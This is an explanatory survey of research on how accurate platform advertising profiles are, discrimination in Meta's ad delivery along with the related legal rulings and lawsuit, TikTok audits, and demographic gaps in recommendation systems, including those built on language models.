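*Overprofiling Analysis on Major Internet Players* (Caravaca, González-Cabañas and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of these audits. Its 154 participants, from 25 countries, rated more than 45,000 of their assigned interests from one star (irrelevant) to five (very relevant). The researchers also recorded which interests Facebook, LinkedIn and Twitter (now X) cited as the reason for showing an advertisement.

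| Platform | Four or five stars | One star | Four or five stars, among interests used in advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 42.0% | 21.1% | 49.7% |
| Google | 40.1% | 23.6% | Not available |
| Facebook | 38.6% | 29.5% | 61.5% |
| Twitter | 36.7% | 36.1% | 62.1% |

The North Carolina team found that 29 percent of the interests Facebook assigned to users were wrong, while Caravaca and colleagues found that 61 percent were rated less than relevant, including 29 percent that got only one star. These results are consistent if about three in ten interests are plainly wrong and another three in ten are things the user doesn't much care about. Critics can therefore report a higher error rate than platforms by counting the second group as errors too.

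Platforms could avoid much of this error by deleting the interests they have little evidence for. Caravaca and colleagues found that the longer a user's list was, the larger the share of irrelevant interests on it. They also tried a simpler method, giving each participant the 25 most common topics among the websites they had visited in the past two months. Participants rated 46.7 percent of these topics as relevant, a higher share than for any of the four platforms. A company that assigns hundreds of interests is accepting weak evidence, presumably because an extra label does it little harm.

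### Gender, age and home ownership

Google's labels have tested as the most accurate. *Analysis of Google Ads Settings Over Time* (Reitinger, Wen and colleagues, 2023) followed the advertising profiles of 158 Americans for a week in late 2022. Google had the right gender for 95 percent of those it labelled and the right age band for 89 percent. Using data from 2016, Tschantz and colleagues had found it right at most about 75 percent of the time.

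Many users give Google their gender and age when they open an account, so these figures do not show that it has become good at *inferring* them. Labels that people seldom supply are a better test. In the audit by Caravaca and colleagues, Google was right about gender for 94 percent of users and age for 84 percent, but about home ownership for only 66 percent and relationship status for 62 percent. The home ownership label has just two values, owner and renter, so a system that gave everyone the more common answer might do about as well.

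In Reitinger and colleagues' study, Google labelled the gender of four non-binary participants and was wrong about all four. Bowker and Star describe this kind of misfit, in which people don't fit a system's categories. The errors are barely visible in the overall accuracy of 95 percent.

Twitter's gender labels may also have been worse for some groups. Fosch-Villaronga, Poulsen and colleagues (2021), in *A little bird told me your gender*, surveyed 109 users in May 2020, and 19 percent said that Twitter had their gender wrong. This included six of 24 gay men (25 percent) and two of 25 straight men (8 percent), which the researchers take as confirmation that Twitter was feminising gay men. But if Twitter had been equally accurate for both groups, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in seven. Most respondents also did not know whether they had told Twitter their gender,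 so some of the labels may not have been inferences. The hypothesis is reasonable, since a model that has learned how typical men write may do badly with men who write differently, but testing it would require a much bigger survey.

YouTube and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, now estimate users' ages to decide who should get the protections meant for minors. Google's advertising labels are a poor guide to how well this works, because the participants in both studies were adults. However, the labels were least accurate for the youngest adults, placing eight of the 29 participants aged 18 to 24 in an older band.

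The accuracy of a profile depends heavily on base rates. Suppose that 100 of a service's 1,000 users are under 18, and that its model correctly flags 90 of them but also flags 5 percent of the adults. It will flag 45 adults, so a third of the people it treats as children will be adults, and it will miss ten children. Changing the cut-off to reduce one error would increase the other. Both errors matter more than a wrong guess about someone's interests, since an adult may have to provide identity documents to regain access and a child may see material that the service meant to keep from children.

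### What richer data can reveal

Personal traits can be easier to predict than brokers' poor record suggests. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues recount a 2013 study in which Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel predicted traits from the pages people had liked on Facebook. They predicted gender with 93 percent accuracy from about 250 likes per person, about 70 percent from five likes and about 60 percent from one. The scores were 88 percent for whether a man was gay, 75 percent for whether a woman was a lesbian and 67 percent for whether someone was single.

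The 88 percent is how often the model ranked a gay man above a straight one, not the share of labels that were correct. The accuracy score for Allegheny County's child protection tool also measures ranking. Suppose that 5 percent of men are gay and that a company labels as gay the 5 percent of men with the highest scores. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, only about 42 percent of those labels will be right. That is a lift of about 8, which would be very valuable to an advertiser. The labels would also seriously invade the privacy of the men correctly labelled and, in some countries, endanger everyone given the label.

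Income is harder to predict. In 2019 Sandra Matz and colleagues predicted people's incomes from their Facebook likes and status updates. The predictions had a correlation of up to 0.43 with actual incomes, which means they accounted for at most about 18 percent (0.43 squared) of the variation in income. Predictions this accurate could help a company rank its customers roughly by income, but the company could not use them to determine what a particular customer earns.

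When brokers inferred a "male" label from a cookie, it was right less than half the time in the panel test, while a few hundred likes predicted gender very well. The categories are equally crude in both cases, but the likes came from one known person who had chosen them, whereas a cookie may record a whole family's browsing.

Language models can interpret text and pictures, which extends this kind of inference to material that older systems could not use. For *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) built an app called PRIVA-SEE to test what such a model could infer from a phone. With the owner's permission, the app collects contacts, calendar entries, the current location and ten photographs. It gives priority to photographs likely to be revealing, such as those in folders with names like "private" or "secret". The model then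 guesses at sensitive traits and gives a reason for each guess.

After 465 people used the app and judged its guesses, Radway and colleagues concluded that it could often make accurate and invasive inferences about users and people they knew. This conclusion doesn't include an error rate, and the app used a scoring rule to choose which guesses to show participants, so it may have left out weaker ones. However, the app saw only a small part of what was on each phone, and the researchers expect companies with more computing power to do better.

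Unlike advertising segments, these inferences don't have to fit a fixed list of categories, because a model can describe someone in a sentence. A description could include that a user is non-binary, or that she rents a flat but owns a house elsewhere. This reduces some of the errors caused by having too few categories, but the model can still be wrong, and a wrong guess that comes with a plausible reason may be more convincing than a wrong label.

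### How can a wrong label lead to a good prediction?

The "dog owners" segment was useful to a pet-food company although most people in it had no dog. Targeting people by labels that are mostly wrong can also bring an advertisement more clicks. Suppose 10 percent of users are runners, and 4 percent of runners click on an advertisement for running shoes, compared with 0.5 percent of other users. If a shop shows the advertisement to 10,000 random users, it gets 40 clicks from runners and 45 from others, or 85 in all. If it shows the advertisement to 10,000 users labelled as runners, and only 40 percent of the labels are right, it gets 160 clicks from runners and 30 from others, or 190 in all, which is more than twice as many.

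A platform can also hold a label without relying on it. In the audit by Caravaca and colleagues, 39 percent of the interests Facebook had assigned were relevant, compared with 62 percent of the interests behind actual advertisements. Part of the difference may come from advertisers, who tend to choose popular interests, which users rated as more relevant. Caravaca and colleagues also infer that the platforms can tell which interests are stronger and don't tell users. If so, the list a user can inspect is a poor guide to what the platform's models predict about her. A study that finds most of the list irrelevant may considerably understate the accuracy of the advertising.

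An incorrect label can still be useful to an advertiser. A platform may label a woman "male" because she mostly watches videos about engines, and she may also be more likely than the average man to buy motor oil. For a company selling motor oil, the label loosely identifies people who behave in a certain way. It does harm if another advertiser takes it literally and, for example, doesn't invite her to cancer screening for women.

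The risk grows when a broker sells a label to someone who will use it for another purpose. Insurers buy such data. The Record quotes a marketing executive whom profiles wrongly described as a heavy drinker and smoker.

### Do people know their own interests?

Nearly all these studies assume that what people say about themselves is true, which is a sound assumption for a voter's age but a weaker one for tastes. An advertiser might object, as Bashir and colleagues point out, that someone may not realise she is interested in a new car until she sees one advertised. People may also deny an interest that embarrasses them, such as gambling or celebrity gossip, even if they spend hours on it.

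Bashir and colleagues tested this objection by asking participants about the advertisements as well as the interests. Participants usually found advertisements useful when they had rated the underlying interest as relevant, and seldom when they had not. So most labels that users called irrelevant did not reveal wants they were unaware of. However, the answers depend on memory, and people may forget advertisements that meant nothing to them.

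Self-reports about age and gender also have weaknesses. Members of paid survey panels sometimes give false details, which makes correct labels look wrong. Profiles also change while researchers are studying them. Reitinger and colleagues found that the number of attributes in the typical participant's Google profile changed at least 28 times in a week, and that Google labelled two participants male on one occasion and female on another. Researchers who check a profile only once can therefore record a label that disappears within hours, or miss one that has already been used and removed.

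## Does advertising delivery treat groups differently?

A profile affects a user only when a system acts on it. In ad delivery, the platform uses its predictions to choose who sees an ad from among the people the advertiser has made eligible. An employer can therefore target a job ad equally at men and women and still reach mostly men.

The platform's choice of who sees an ad matters more than it used to. After the lawsuits over its targeting menus, Facebook stopped American advertisers from using age, gender or postcode to target ads for housing, jobs and credit. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, point out that if advertisers respond by choosing larger audiences, the platform does more of the selecting.

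### How Meta's auction works

Each time a user of Facebook or Instagram scrolls to a space for an advertisement, Meta's software holds an instant auction among the advertisements she is eligible to see. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for scoring them:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

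The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click a link. The quality score rates the advertisement's text and pictures. The advertisement with the highest total value wins the space. Advertisers usually set only a budget and let Meta bid for them, so Meta's models determine the bid, the estimated action rate and the quality score.

Suppose a job advertisement has a bid of 10 and a quality score of 0.05. The model predicts that Tom has a 2 percent chance of clicking on it and Ruth a 1.5 percent chance. The advertisement's total value is 10 × 0.020 + 0.05 = 0.25 for Tom and 10 × 0.015 + 0.05 = 0.20 for Ruth. If the best rival advertisement has a total value of 0.22 for both, Tom sees the job and Ruth does not, however often she opens the app, as long as the scores stay the same.

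The predictions in this example could be perfectly accurate. If 1,000 people like Tom and 1,000 people like Ruth all saw the advertisement, 20 of the first group and 15 of the second would click. People like Ruth make up 15 of the 35 who are interested, yet the auction shows the job to none of them. In practice the rivals change from one auction to the next, so a group with slightly lower predictions will usually still see an advertisement, but less often.

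Prices can have the same effect even when the predictions are equal. If Ruth also had a 2 percent chance of clicking, the job ad would score 0.25 for her too. But if cosmetics companies were competing for women's attention and the top competing ad scored 0.27, she still wouldn't see the job ad.

### Early evidence

In 2013 Latanya Sweeney reported that Google was more likely to show advertisements suggesting an arrest record when she searched for names given mostly to Black babies than for names given mostly to white ones. In 2015 Amit Datta and colleagues found that Google accounts set to female saw fewer advertisements related to high-paying jobs. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, note that neither study could separate the effect of Google's software from that of competing advertisers or users' own activity.

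In 2019, Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker reported that more men than women saw an advertisement for careers in science and technology that they had aimed at both sexes. Lack of interest among women did not explain the gap, because women were more likely than men to click on the advertisement. Lambrecht and Tucker suggested that women were more expensive to reach because other advertisers also wanted their attention.

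Ali and colleagues ran the same advertisement on Facebook with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55 percent of the audience at the lowest budgets and less than 45 percent at the highest. An advertiser with a small budget can therefore reach more men than women without meaning to.

### Same audience, different advertisements

To isolate the effect of an advertisement's content, Ali and colleagues ran different advertisements at the same time, with the same budget and the same eligible audience. Having more men online or a rival advertiser bidding high for women would affect all the advertisements, so any difference between their audiences should come from how the platform handles their content.

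Facebook reports the gender and region of the people an advertisement reached, but not their race. To infer race, the researchers used North Carolina's public voter records to build an audience of white voters from some regions and Black voters from others. If the audience included only Black voters from Charlotte, for example, they could infer that a viewer there was Black. They could not infer race for the about 10 percent of views that came from outside the chosen regions.

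Researchers advertised eleven kinds of job, using five different pictures for each and linking to real vacancies. The advertisements for lumber industry jobs reached audiences that were up to 90 percent male and up to 72 percent white. Those for supermarket cashiers reached audiences that were up to 85 percent female, and those for taxi drivers up to 75 percent Black.

Advertisements for luxury rentals reached an audience that was about 73 percent Black, while the audience for cheap houses to buy was about 51 percent Black. A plain link to Google, which ran at the same time, reached about the same share of Black users as the luxury rentals. The advertisement for cheap houses therefore departed from the usual pattern, although its even split would look fair without that comparison.

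Ali and colleagues say that their results describe only their own advertisements, and they do not consider every skew wrong. A bodybuilding advertisement that reaches mostly men may reinforce a stereotype, but it probably breaks no law and does women little harm. A job advertisement with the same skew is more likely to be illegal and to harm women.

### Could qualifications explain it?

Facebook could reply that more men than women have worked in the lumber industry, so the advertisement went to the people most likely to be qualified. American law allows employers to favour people with the qualifications a job requires. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann therefore looked for pairs of jobs with similar requirements but different workforces. For example, Domino's and Instacart both hire delivery drivers, but about 98 percent of Domino's drivers were men, while more than half of Instacart's were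 women.

In February 2021 the researchers advertised jobs at Domino's and Instacart, software engineering jobs at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales jobs at a jeweller and a car dealer. Within each pair, the advertisements used neutral wording and pictures and targeted the same roughly balanced audience. If delivery depended only on qualifications, both advertisements in a pair should have been shown to about the same proportion of women. On Facebook the proportions differed. For instance, men made up a larger share of those shown the Domino's advertisement than of those shown the Instacart one, matching the difference between the companies' workforces.

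The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn, which suggests that advertising auctions do not inevitably skew delivery, though the test could have missed a small effect. In the smallest campaigns, with about 340 views per advertisement, a gap of less than roughly 7.5 percentage points would not have been statistically significant.

*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) applied the same idea to colleges. In the United States, Black students make up 25 percent of enrolment at for-profit colleges and 14 percent at public ones. For-profit colleges have historically targeted racial minorities in recruitment, and many of their graduates do poorly in the job market. The researchers paired three for-profit colleges with public universities, for example matching Strayer University with Colorado State. To limit the effect of applicants'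 qualifications and location, they chose colleges that accepted about half or more of their applicants and offered part-time degrees online.

The researchers ran each pair twice. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, later sued Meta over the study's findings. Its *Complaint* (2025) gives one example from each of the three experiments.

| Advertisements | Black share of for-profit college's audience | Black share of public college's audience | Runs with a significant gap |
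|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text and pictures | 54.0% | 46.6% | 5 of 6 |
| Colleges' own advertisements | 54.6% | 42.4% | 6 of 6 |
| Colleges' own, for-profits with past legal scrutiny | 52.6% | 44.3% | 4 of 6 |

The group chose these examples for a lawsuit, so they may not be typical. But the for-profit college's advertisement reached a larger share of Black users in all 18 runs. The gaps are much smaller than those between the advertisements for lumber workers and cashiers, which is unsurprising because these advertisements were so similar.

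The colleges' own advertisements probably widened the gap because they showed people of different races. The complaint describes a 2022 study by Northeastern University researchers that changed only the person in the picture. Advertisements showing Black people reached more Black users. So an advertiser that picks a photograph to appeal to one group may unknowingly reduce how many other people see the advertisement.

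These pairs of advertisements control for qualifications but not for differences in users' interests. Women may click on Instacart's advertisement more than men do because more women shop there, and Black users may know more people who went to Strayer. Imana and colleagues tried to limit such familiarity by choosing non-elite colleges and targeting people in other states, but they could not remove every difference.

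### Prices, clicks or stereotypes?

Prices probably explain only a small part of the largest gaps. In the budget experiment, spending fifty times as much changed the share of men by a little over ten percentage points, whereas men made up 90 percent of the audience for some lumber advertisements and 15 percent for some cashier advertisements.

Running advertisements in pairs does not fully remove the effect of price. Suppose women cost more to reach, and the model predicts that one advertisement will get more clicks than the other from both sexes. The more popular advertisement can win expensive auctions that the other loses, and so reach more women, even though the model predicts that women and men are equally likely to click on it. If the price of reaching Black and white users also differs, this could account for some of the seven-point gap in the college tests.

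Real differences in how often men and women click are harder to rule out as a cause of skewed delivery. Ali and colleagues ran a bodybuilding advertisement and a cosmetics advertisement for six and a half hours, then swapped their pictures. Within an hour, the gender balance of the two audiences had also reversed, although men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly. The shift was therefore evidently not a response to observed clicks.

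The researchers then took five pictures likely to interest men and five likely to interest women and made them 98 percent transparent. Users saw a white square, but the image data remained in the file. When all American adults were eligible to see the ads, men made up about 60 percent of the audience for the "male" squares and about 45 percent for the "female" squares, similar to the results for the visible pictures. Users could not have reacted differently to squares that looked the same, so the skew almost certainly came from software that analysed the files and predicted who would be interested.

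That software most likely learned its associations from what people had clicked on before. Kim (2020), in *Manipulating Opportunity*, argues that predictions based on past behaviour will tend to reproduce the segregation of the American labour market, whatever caused it, though she acknowledges that the exact mechanism is unclear. Stereotypes and real differences are therefore not entirely separate explanations. A model may correctly predict that women click on lumber jobs less often on average and still be wrong about a woman who wants one. If she is never shown the advertisement, the model also gets little data that could correct the error.

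Two pieces of evidence suggest that users' preferences do not fully explain the differences in delivery. In Lambrecht and Tucker's study, women saw the advertisement less often than men, although they were more likely to click on it. The US Department of Justice tested housing advertisements for a mostly white town and a mostly Black one. It alleged that Facebook steered users by race and that users' expressed interest in living in either town did not explain the pattern.

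A better test would compare each group's predicted and actual click rates for the same advertisement. If women clicked on advertisements for lumber jobs more often than the model predicted, the model would be underestimating their interest. If the two rates matched, the predictions would be accurate on average, and critics would have to argue that accuracy does not justify withholding a job advertisement. Meta has the data for this comparison, but outside researchers see only totals for the people an advertisement reached.

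Users have even less information. Ali and colleagues observe that a reader curious about advertisements aimed at another group could buy a different newspaper. A Facebook user can delete some of the interests on her profile, but she can't see or remove a prediction that she is *not* interested in working at a lumber yard.

### Rulings in the Netherlands and France

The campaign group Global Witness ran similar tests in Europe. It took real vacancies from the job site Indeed and paid to advertise them on Facebook with neutral wording and pictures. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann, describes the results in *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an interview Anadolu Ajansı published in October 2026. Facebook showed electrician and mechanic jobs mainly to men, and teaching and hairdressing jobs mainly to women.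 Tests in the Netherlands and France gave similar results.

Unlike the Domino's and Instacart pair, these tests do not rule out differences in qualifications, because different jobs call for different skills. Two national equality bodies still found them sufficient evidence of discrimination. In 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary had used an advertising algorithm with a discriminatory effect and failed in its duty of care to Dutch users. It found discrimination by sex but not by age, although the complainants had also reported differences between age groups. Meta argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. In late 2025 France's Défenseur des droits also found unlawful discrimination and gave Meta three months to correct it.

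According to Bannor, who opposed Meta in the case, Meta acknowledged at the Dutch hearing that its algorithm uses gender, along with age, interests and location. If so, the system does not need to infer gender from proxies, at least in Europe. In the United States, Meta has said that its delivery models for housing, job and credit advertisements do not use the protected traits that people report about themselves. Under a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department, it also adjusts the delivery of housing advertisements to reduce skew. It has extended this adjustment to job and credit advertisements, but not to education.

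### Equal Rights Center v. Meta

That omission is the background to a lawsuit that the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation in Washington, filed against Meta in February 2025. The Center alleges that Meta steers advertisements for for-profit colleges towards Black users and those for public colleges towards white users. It argues that Facebook and Instagram are "public accommodations", meaning businesses open to the public, and that the local Human Rights Act forbids them to give Black users a worse service. It also accuses Meta of deceiving consumers by promising relevant advertisements while choosing them partly by race.

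Meta asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the organisation had not identified the consumers it was acting for and had shown neither intentional discrimination nor an unjustified disparate impact. Meta also said the complaint included no figures on how many Black users in the city, if any, had received such advertisements. It also relied on Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people publish on them.

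In July 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia rejected all these arguments in the *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Section 230 did not protect Meta at this stage because the alleged harm came from how Meta directed the advertisements, not from what the colleges had written in them. Plaintiffs in other cases about ad delivery could use the same reasoning.

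A court considering a motion to dismiss has to assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decide only whether they would amount to a violation. The judge therefore did not decide whether Meta's ad delivery differs by race in Washington, or whether the company can justify any difference. The case was still pending in November 2025.

On the merits, Meta argues that it shows people the advertisements most relevant to them and that any disparities even out at scale, according to *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* (Brody, 2025). Brody rejects this defence, though he is not neutral, since he used to lead the legal team that developed the case. He cites a 1950 Supreme Court ruling on segregated railway dining, which held that a railway could not justify refusing to serve a passenger by arguing that "on the average, persons like him are served". If the same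 principle applies to advertising, accurate predictions about Black users as a group would not excuse Meta for treating an individual Black user differently.

The comparison is limited because the railway separated passengers by race openly and deliberately, whereas an auction may exclude someone based on a predicted click rate. The plaintiffs would have to show that race or a proxy for it affected that prediction, unless they relied on disparate impact instead. The claim that disparities even out is weaker. They might cancel out across many advertisements if their direction varied, but it was the same in every run of the college study. A Black user who sees many college advertisements would therefore probably see more for-profit ones than a similar white user.

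### TikTok in 2026

Recent audits of TikTok start from the user instead of the advertisement. Researchers create accounts that differ in one respect and record what each account is shown. *From Scroll to Sale* (Sabri, Mai and colleagues, 2026) used 56 automated accounts to view about 80,000 videos in March and April 2026, of which 30 percent were advertisements.

To test demographics, the study used 24 accounts that gave their age as 26 or 46 and had a typically male or female name. The younger accounts received about 89 more advertisements each than the older ones, after adjusting for the number of videos they watched. Gender made no significant difference to the number of advertisements, and neither age nor gender significantly changed the kinds of product advertised. Accounts on the cheapest phones received more advertisements than those on the most expensive, but this difference could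 easily be chance.

These findings do not show that TikTok treats men and women alike. A name was the only sign of an account's gender, and TikTok may ignore names because they are unreliable. The accounts also followed the same routine for scrolling, liking and sharing, so a system that infers gender from behaviour had almost no evidence to use. Real men and women behave differently, which could lead a prediction to treat them differently. The researchers also did not place a job or housing advertisement and see whom it reached, as the Facebook studies did.

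The EU's Digital Services Act forbids platforms to show minors advertisements based on profiling. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) tested this on TikTok in December 2025 with pairs of accounts in Germany, one aged 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. Each pair showed an interest in a single topic for ten days. The researchers counted advertisements that somebody had paid TikTok to show separately from promotional videos by brands and influencers, nearly all of which were unlabelled.

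| Interest | Paid advertisements, minor | Paid advertisements, adult | Promotional videos matching interest, minor | Promotional videos matching interest, adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 21 | 6 | 92% | 64% |
| Fitness | 0 | 301 | 89% | 92% |
| Gaming | 7 | 208 | 93% | 88% |

The two minors interested in fitness and gaming saw almost no paid advertisements, and the few that reached minors did not consistently match their interests. Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok was complying with the ban. But influencers' promotional videos matched the minors' interests very closely. The ban does not cover these videos because the Act defines an advertisement as something a platform is paid to promote, and sponsors pay the influencer instead.

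Some of the differences in the table may be due to chance, because there was only one account for each combination of age and interest. The close match is also partly due to the design, because the accounts watched, liked and saved every video on their topic and skipped the rest. Any system that recommends more of what a user likes would send beauty videos, many of them promotional, to an account that does this with beauty videos. The profile of the 16-year-old beauty fan was accurate, and Solarova and colleagues object to using it to sell to her. They want the law to define advertising by its commercial purpose, so that the ban also covers promotional videos that reach minors through TikTok's ordinary recommendations.

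## Do recommendation systems serve some people worse than others?

Recommendation systems can serve some users badly by poorly predicting what they like. They can also disadvantage musicians, shopkeepers and job-seekers by rarely recommending them to others.

### Learning one person's taste from other people

Collaborative filtering predicts what someone will like from the choices of people with similar histories. In a common version called matrix factorisation, a model computes a row of numbers, or vector, for each item as well as each user. It multiplies the user's first number by the item's first number, does the same with the second numbers and so on, and adds up the results:

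predicted rating = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …

If Ana's vector is (2, 0.5) and a film's is (2, 1), the model predicts that she will give the film 2 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 stars. The software sets the numbers in these vectors by starting with random ones and adjusting them to make the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings, averaged over all ratings, as small as possible.

That average favours the majority. Suppose 100 users each rate ten thrillers and ten musicals, with 1 for a like and 0 for a dislike. Ninety of them like every thriller and no musicals, and the other ten like every musical and no thrillers. If the model has only one number for each user and one for each film, it cannot represent both tastes. Representing the majority taste causes 100 errors and representing the minority taste would cause 900, so the model learns the majority taste and predicts that the musical fans will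 like nothing.

| Users | Ratings | Correct with one number each | Correct with two numbers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 thriller fans | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 10 musical fans | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| All | 2,000 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

The smaller model is right about 95 percent of all ratings but wrong about every film that the musical fans like. Adding a second number fixes this, so the error came from the model's size and not from comparing people with one another. Real models use many more numbers, but they also have to represent many more tastes, and they have few examples of the rare ones to learn from.

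### What counts as unfair?

Researchers usually compare recommendation quality between groups by hiding some of the films each user has watched and checking how many the model recommends. If the model recommends fewer of women's hidden films than men's, women are getting worse recommendations.

Calibration is a different test, which measures whether a list matches the user's own mix of interests. Suppose 70 percent of the films Ana watches are dramas and 30 percent are comedies. A calibrated list of ten would have seven dramas and three comedies. But a system guessing the genre of her next film would do best by always guessing drama, which would be right 70 percent of the time. Guessing drama seven times in ten and comedy three times in ten would be right only 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Pursuing accuracy can therefore leave out a person's lesser interests, and comparing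 groups will not reveal this if it happens to everyone.

Exposure measures how often, or how near the top, the system shows each group's work. Low exposure hurts creators, sellers and job candidates. Raising a group's exposure can conflict with calibration, because a calibrated list for someone who mostly plays male musicians will contain few women.

As with advertising, how much these gaps matter depends on what the system recommends. *Bias Disparity in Recommendation Systems* (2018) treats gender differences in recommended clothes as natural but those in job postings or information as undesirable. Gaps in health advice and creators' incomes are undesirable too.

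### Who gets worse recommendations?

*All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?* (Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues, 2018) compared recommendation quality by age and gender in two data sets. Quality differed between groups, and the differences "sometimes, but not always" followed group size, so smaller groups did not always get worse recommendations.

*Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson, 2021) repeated the study using matrix factorisation on records from 358,868 users of the music service Last.fm and 6,040 users of the film site MovieLens. Recommendations were worse for women than for men, and they got worse with age. But how much a person used the service predicted recommendation quality better than demographics did. Neophytou and colleagues suggest that people who get poor recommendations may use the service less,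 which gives the model less to learn from and makes their recommendations worse still. A platform might therefore narrow the gap by learning more from short histories, without knowing anyone's age or sex.

These tests can also make a system look better than it is, because they measure how well it predicts what people have already chosen. If a listener cannot find the jazz she wants and settles for chart hits, her choices are easy to predict, so the system will score well even though it serves her badly.

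A recommendation system can serve one group worse than another even when its training data is balanced between them. *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (2026) studied the effect of balancing the data used to train a language model to make recommendations. Balancing by gender widened the quality gap between men and women from 0.45 to 1.21 percentage points, while balancing by age narrowed the gap between age groups.

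### Popularity bias and feedback loops

A system with little data on someone's taste often recommends popular items. In the example, it would recommend thrillers to the fans of musicals. Researchers call it popularity bias when a system recommends popular items even to people they do not suit.

Recommendations also affect what creators earn. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.87 for how a model from the streaming service Deezer distributed recommendations among artists when researchers ran it on Spotify playlists. On this scale, 0 means that every artist gets the same share and 1 means that a single artist gets everything. Some inequality would exist without recommendations, because listeners like some songs more than others. But songs that were common in the training data got more than their share of recommendations, and many rare ones got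 none.

A feedback loop can widen a small lead. Suppose two equally good songs have 60 and 40 plays, and the system recommends only the leader to the next 100 listeners, who all play it. The leader now has 160 plays to the other song's 40, and its share has grown from 60 to 80 percent. The system seems to have chosen well, although none of those listeners heard the other song.

The size of the bias depends on the method. *Hidden Author Bias in Book Recommendation* (2022) found that most of the collaborative-filtering methods it tested recommended a larger share of American-authored books than users' own reading contained. Three kinds of matrix factorisation did not, nor did they favour popular books. *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation* (2018) found that common methods also differed in the gender mix of the authors they recommended. Recommendation systems therefore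 do not all have to favour the majority, and engineers who measure these skews can choose a method that reduces them.

### News and recruitment

News recommendations can differ by gender even if the platform ignores gender. In *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 160 automated YouTube accounts. Half mostly watched videos about cars, sport and gaming, which attract more men, and half mostly watched how-to, style and personal videos, which attract more women. A fifth of every account's clicks went to news and politics. The political videos YouTube recommended to the two groups differed in topic, ideological leaning and the political figures they featured.

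Tan and colleagues reproduced the gap with a simple collaborative-filtering model, which shows that such a system could produce it from viewing habits alone. The experiment suggests that a taste for style videos can change which political content a person sees, and few users would think to check this. It does not show that either half got worse political information.

In recruitment, the people at risk are the candidates being ranked. LinkedIn Talent Search gives recruiters a ranked list of candidates, and in 2019 the company described a rule for keeping these lists balanced by gender. If 30 percent of suitable candidates are women, women must fill 30 percent of the top places, rounded up or down to a whole number, wherever the list is cut off. The first ten places must therefore include three women, but the first three may include none.

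*An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, by Behzad, Devic and colleagues, examines rankings of about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches. In many searches, minority groups were under-represented near the top, where recruiters are most likely to look. Some groups' positions also varied more from day to day, so a recruiter who repeated a search was less likely to find the same person. The researchers inferred gender from first names, and these inferences matched their manual labels 95 percent of the time. They used a cheaper version of the product that searches only the account holder's extended network, so a large employer might see different results.

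LinkedIn has trouble checking for racial gaps because only about 6 percent of its American members have told it their race, and it has to estimate the race of the others. Fortune (2020) describes an alternative, which applies a measure normally used for income inequality to things like the number of job listings the site recommends to each user. This can show that some people get very few listings, but not who they are.

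### When a language model makes the recommendation

Collaborative filtering needs a record of who chose what, but a language model can judge a post by reading it, which might help authors who have no audience yet. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 10,000 posts from X by 1,000 people who had given their age, race and other traits in a survey. Three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, repeatedly picked ten posts out of a hundred.

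Even when the models were given only the text, authors aged 65 and over made up a larger share of the chosen posts than of the rejected ones, by 3.5 percentage points. Black authors made up a smaller share of the chosen posts than of the rejected ones, by 1.6 to 2.7 points. Subject matter explains part of the age gap. All three models were more likely to choose posts about news and social concerns, which made up 49 percent of posts by the oldest authors and 15 percent of those by the youngest.

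Showing the models each post's likes and its author's follower count generally widened the gaps. Adding the author's race, age and sex made little further difference, so withholding those facts would have done little to narrow the gaps. The instructions mattered more. The average skew was about three times as large when Pagan and colleagues asked for controversial posts as when they asked for popular ones. But when the models saw only the text, no demographic trait accounted for more than half a percent of the variation in which posts they chose. The experiment also did not include personalised feeds, which could increase or reduce the skew.

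People who ask a chatbot for recommendations also reveal information about themselves. *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026) lists names, occupations and writing style among the clues models can pick up. *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations* (2026) found that models often suggested different restaurants and products when the same request came in Indian English instead of American English. Different suggestions are not necessarily worse, and some may suit the user better.

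Lower salary advice is easier to call a harm. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) found that language models recommended salaries averaging $2,408 more when the prompt described the person as a man. The pattern was the same in a second experiment that signalled gender only through names.

The evidence is weaker for job suggestions. *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes* (2026) found that stated gender had no significant effect on the job or industry suggested, though it did affect the adjectives describing the candidate. *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (2025) gives sample answers in which men got more senior and better-paid suggestions, but samples can mislead because a chatbot seldom gives the same answer twice.

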